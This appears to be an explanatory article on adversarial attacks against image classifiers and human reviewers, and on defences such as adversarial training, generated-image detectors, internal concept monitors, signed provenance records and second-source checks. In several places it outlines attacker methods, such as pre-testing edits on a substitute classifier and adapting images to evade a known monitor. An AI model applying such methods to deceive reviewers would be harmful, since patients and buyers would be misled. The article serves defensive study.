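Suppose a hospital has two checks that each miss 10% of altered scans. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same scan 1% of the time. If they always miss the same scans, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. For miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the share that gets past both checks is

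$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With two rates of 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times $\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 already lets 5.5% through.

Realistic edits make the errors of software and people correlated. Suppose a classifier and a radiologist each check the same 1,000 altered scans. Eighty are convincing enough to fool both, and each check misses another 20 for separate reasons, such as a badly set threshold or a tired radiologist. Each check misses 100 scans, and about 80 get past both, compared with about 10 if their errors were independent. The overlap may grow if the radiologist sees the classifier's result first and leans toward it. Attackers can also increase it by discarding pictures that look wrong to them and testing the rest on a substitute classifier.

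*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measures shared errors, though only for pixel-bounded attacks on tiny photographs. Attacks that changed pixel values by at most 8/255 fooled the study's best classifier on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. The three people who labelled those 2,629 images were wrong about 36% of them on average, so the classifier and a typical labeller both failed on roughly 9.5% of the whole test set. Some of these human errors were unrelated to the attack, because people also misjudged some of the unaltered versions.

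The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. On about 280 of these (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, so a human reviewer would probably have approved them.

### Restoring the right class or raising an alarm

Some defences aim to give the right answer despite the attack, while others only warn that something is wrong. A hospital that learns someone altered a scan still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer, and has to find the original or scan the patient again.

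| Defence | What it provides when it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The right class | The attack resembles the ones used in training |
| Detection of generated or edited images | A warning | Traces of the generator or editor survive |
| Monitoring of internal concepts | A warning | The attack causes unusual activity in the classifier |
| Signed provenance record | A warning, or the original if someone kept it | The camera and the scene in front of it are honest |
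| Trusted second source | Often the right class | The attacker cannot alter both sources |
| Reviewer training | Usually a warning | The manipulation leaves signs that people can learn |

### Training on noise and training on visible changes

Adversarial training against pixel noise can still improve. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes adversarial training on large amounts of generated data as arguably the most effective way so far to use diffusion models for this purpose. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. Part of the shortfall comes from scoring classifiers on attacked images that no longer fit their labels. The study's best classifier was right on 73.7% of attacked images, and on 79.5%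 after the researchers removed the 727 such images.

None of this protects against a change of colour or angle. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, extended adversarial training to changes that people can see and name. Their attack applies five changes $A_k$ in turn, to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation:

$$x' = A_5(\ldots A_2(A_1(x;\delta_1);\delta_2)\ldots;\delta_5).$$

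Each $\delta_k$ is a single number, such as an angle, within a permitted range. The attacker follows the gradient to find the values that raise the classifier's loss most, and also searches for the most damaging order. The order matters because brightening, for example, can turn pale areas pure white, and changing the contrast afterwards cannot restore their detail. Training then works as it does for noise, using images with these worst-case changes and pixel noise.

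The table shows the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

| Training | Unaltered images | Hue attack | All five visible changes | All five and pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Against pixel noise | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Against visible changes and noise | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Training against noise left the network worse at handling visible changes than ordinary training did. Under the five changes, the noise-trained network kept 14% of its normal accuracy, compared with 27% for the ordinary network and 65% for the network trained on visible changes.

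The gain from special training depends on the attack. Against hue shifts alone, the specially trained network did no better than the ordinary one, and it was 16 points less accurate on unaltered photographs. Leaderboards that rank models by robustness to pixel noise may also be a poor guide to robustness against combined attacks. Among ten top-ranked CIFAR-10 models, Hsiung and colleagues found a rank correlation of less than 0.4 between the two.

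Five adjustable numbers cover only a small part of what a concept-based attacker can do, and they leave out changes such as putting a dog in a new pose or giving a boot an open toe. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack generates new pictures of one particular dog, suggest adversarial training on such pictures but did not test it, and they warn that it may reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Pictures made to fool an ordinary network rarely transferred to networks trained against pixel noise, but they rarely transferred to other ordinary networks either, so that result is weak evidence about the value of such training.

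Computing time is one obstacle to adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attack images. The concept-based attack takes about 75 seconds per picture, so attacking a million training pictures once would keep one GPU busy for almost two and a half years. Training usually goes through the images many times and makes new attacks on each pass, because the classifier keeps changing. Each concept also needs about eight hours of fine-tuning.

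Training a classifier on concept-based attacks can also teach it wrong labels. If an attack has turned a boot into a convincing sandal and the engineer keeps the label "boot", the network learns to call sandals boots. To prevent this, someone would have to check the images, or the attack would need a reliable measure of when an image no longer shows a boot. Training against noise may already have this problem. Preliminary results in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* show that attacks used in training can produce images that no longer fit their labels.

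### Whether human-like classifiers leave only attacks that fool people

If a classifier judged every picture exactly as a careful person does, any picture that fooled it would also fool that person, so having the person check its decisions would catch none of these errors. Real classifiers are far from matching human judgment, but the same reasoning suggests that as they get closer, the attacks that still work will be more deceptive to people.

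There is some evidence of such a shift. Noise computed on ordinary networks barely changes what unhurried viewers report, while larger changes computed on robust networks can make most people name a different animal. The 280 shared errors also came from attacks on a very robust classifier. But people could still recognise the original class in 1,902 (72%) of the 2,629 images that fooled it.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates how far classifiers still have to go. The researchers started from random noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident of a class, such as "cat". They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. One of their measures is

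$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. Images that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest give $d = 10$.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a dimension $d$ of about 10. The images that an ordinary network accepted as one class had a $d$ of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust networks, $d$ was about 250. The researchers could recognise an animal in one of these robust networks' samples for horse, dog and deer, the classes with the lowest $d$. Most other samples still looked like noise to them, and no outside observers judged the images.

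The size of the drop calls for caution because it partly reflects how much harder robust networks are to fool. Each search starts from random noise, which varies in every direction, and stops once the network is confident. An ordinary network needs only a small change, so its samples stay close to that noise, while a robust network needs a larger one. Even so, the noisy samples are images that a robust network accepts and a person would reject, so an attacker still has many ways to fool only the software.

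"Human-like" can also mean several things. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models on 106 tests, including similarity to brain recordings and to human answers. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness to pixel noise, and average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7%. Many of the behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness at the larger noise budgets, although the largest budget was only 1/255.

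A few individual tests predicted robustness well. Hoak and colleagues describe them as measures of texture selectivity, but several score how often a model classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. If a classifier relies on shape, recolouring a boot should affect it less, and the attacker may have to change the boot's outline. People also name objects mainly by shape, so a change to the outline that fools the classifier would be more likely to mislead them too. Human-like vision could plausibly lead to shared mistakes in this way, but the study tested only noise and did not show the altered images to people.

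To test the idea directly, researchers could run the same concept-based attack on classifiers that differ in how human-like they are, and have people label every picture, including those that failed to fool the software. The hospital or marketplace needs to know whether the total number of pictures that fool both people and the software goes up or down. The share of successful attacks that also fool people can rise even when that total doesn't, because the robust classifier resists more of the attacks that fool only the software.

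### Looking for traces of a generator

Detectors of generated images look for statistical traces of the software that made the picture, such as unusual patterns in its fine detail. A convincing fake tumour can still have the wrong noise around it, so a detector may share fewer errors with a radiologist or a diagnosis program than a second opinion on the content would.

Ordinary handling of a picture can weaken the traces that detectors rely on. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) tested detectors on images with 36 kinds of realistic alteration, and describes the lack of robustness to such changes as a persistent limitation of existing detectors. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the most effective publicly described processing tools fooled six leading detectors 25% to 100% of the time.

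Zhang and colleagues propose detection as a defence against their own attack but did not test it, so it is unclear how many of the attack's images a current detector would catch.

A detector can also flag honest listings. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 listings on a marketplace contain an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of other listings. It raises 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are correct. The share of useful alarms will be even lower if many honest sellers use generated backgrounds, because the detector can correctly identify a background as generated when the shoe in front of it is exactly as advertised. If a seller instead uses clever lighting to flatter the shoe, the photo contains no generated pixels for the detector to find.

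### Watching concepts inside the classifier

Another kind of monitor examines the classifier's internal activity. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied how attacks change this activity in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*. They broke down the activations of a late layer into a small set of recurring patterns, which they call concepts, although people cannot always name them. They compared 400 unaltered photographs with 42,000 versions altered by gradient attacks on five networks, and with some versions that had a visible adversarial patch.

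The attacks changed activations only slightly in the early layers but greatly in the deep ones. In the last layers of two networks, some attacks reduced the similarity between the activations for an original image and its altered version to nearly 0.2, where 1 would mean the same direction. The part of the change that made the attack work depended mostly on the target class. Attacks toward "banana" shifted the activations in similar directions whether they started from a fire truck or a zebra, as did different attack methods.

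A monitor could use these regularities by learning the typical direction for each target class, or by checking whether early and late layers are consistent. Suppose noise makes a network classify a photograph of a boot as a sandal. The late layers may respond as if the shoe had an open toe when the early layers contain no sign of one, and the monitor could flag that mismatch. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that their findings could lead to defences, but they analysed attacks and did not build a detector.

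Concept monitoring would probably work less well when the attacker draws an actual open toe, because the picture contains the feature and early and late layers would agree. A monitor is more likely to catch a generated corgi that the classifier calls a pizza, since there should be little visible pizza to support the label. Nobody seems to have tested concept monitoring on either kind of picture. An attacker who knows about the monitor can search for images that it doesn't flag, and many earlier defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

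### Signed records of where an image came from

A provenance record documents who or what made an image and how it has changed since. In a typical system, the camera computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even a single pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches. An editing program can add its own signed entry, so that a viewer can tell whether someone cropped the image or replaced a heel in it.

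Checking an image's digital signature doesn't depend on how convincing the image looks, so it can catch edits that fool both experts and software. This suits hospitals particularly well because they control the scanner. An attacker who inserts a tumour after the image is signed would break the signature. If the scanner also keeps a protected copy, doctors can recover the original and make the right diagnosis.

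A marketplace is harder to protect because the seller controls the camera. The camera will sign a photograph of a misleadingly lit shoe, or of an edited picture on a screen, as it would any other photograph. A missing signature is only a weak warning while many genuine images are unsigned, and an attacker who steals a signing key can make false records look genuine. Provenance therefore helps most when the attack happens after a trusted device has captured the image. How often it would stop concept-based attacks in practice depends on where attackers intervene and how many genuine images are signed, which success rates against classifiers don't measure.

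### Comparing the image with something else

Evidence from a second source can be given to either the software or the person, so that the two checks don't rely on the same image. For example, a border officer can take a live photograph, a radiologist can open an earlier scan, and a buyer can inspect the shoe in person.

A fairly poor check on separate evidence can add more protection than a good check on the altered picture. In the hospital example, two checks miss the same 10% of altered scans. A third opinion on the same scans may leave that rate at 10%, even if it comes from an excellent radiologist. If the third check is instead a comparison with an earlier scan, which misses 20% of alterations but whose misses are unrelated to how convincing the edit looks, only 2% would get past all three.

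The leading detector of morphed passport photographs now catches far more morphs than the single-picture programs of 2020 did. Part of the gain comes from using a live photograph as well, but developers also had several years to improve the software.

How well the comparison works depends on the second source. A patient may have no earlier scan, or the attacker may have altered that one too. A real tumour can also appear between two genuine scans, so a difference between them does not prove tampering. A live photograph of a traveller can resemble a morph because the fraudster designed the morph to look like that traveller. A buyer can check the shoe itself, but only after paying. A marketplace could inspect some products before it releases the money, which would be expensive relative to the price of cheap shoes but more reasonable for watches or cars.

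### What reviewers can learn

Training works best when attacks leave signs that people can learn to spot. Viewers who had learned the typical traces of face morphs accepted far fewer of them, but they were also given "morph" as a possible answer, so the training may not explain the whole difference. Training did not raise the radiologists' average accuracy on the mammograms.

Tests of such training need to include genuine images, because trained reviewers may only have become more suspicious of all images. They should also include attacks that were not used in the training, because a person who has learned to spot one program's mistakes may miss another's. The tests described earlier do not show how well people trained on one kind of concept-based attack recognise a new one.

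It may be easier to teach reviewers when to stop relying on an image than how to spot a manipulated one. A radiologist who sees no sign of tampering in a scan can still notice that a 14-millimetre tumour was absent a month earlier, and order another scan before anyone operates.
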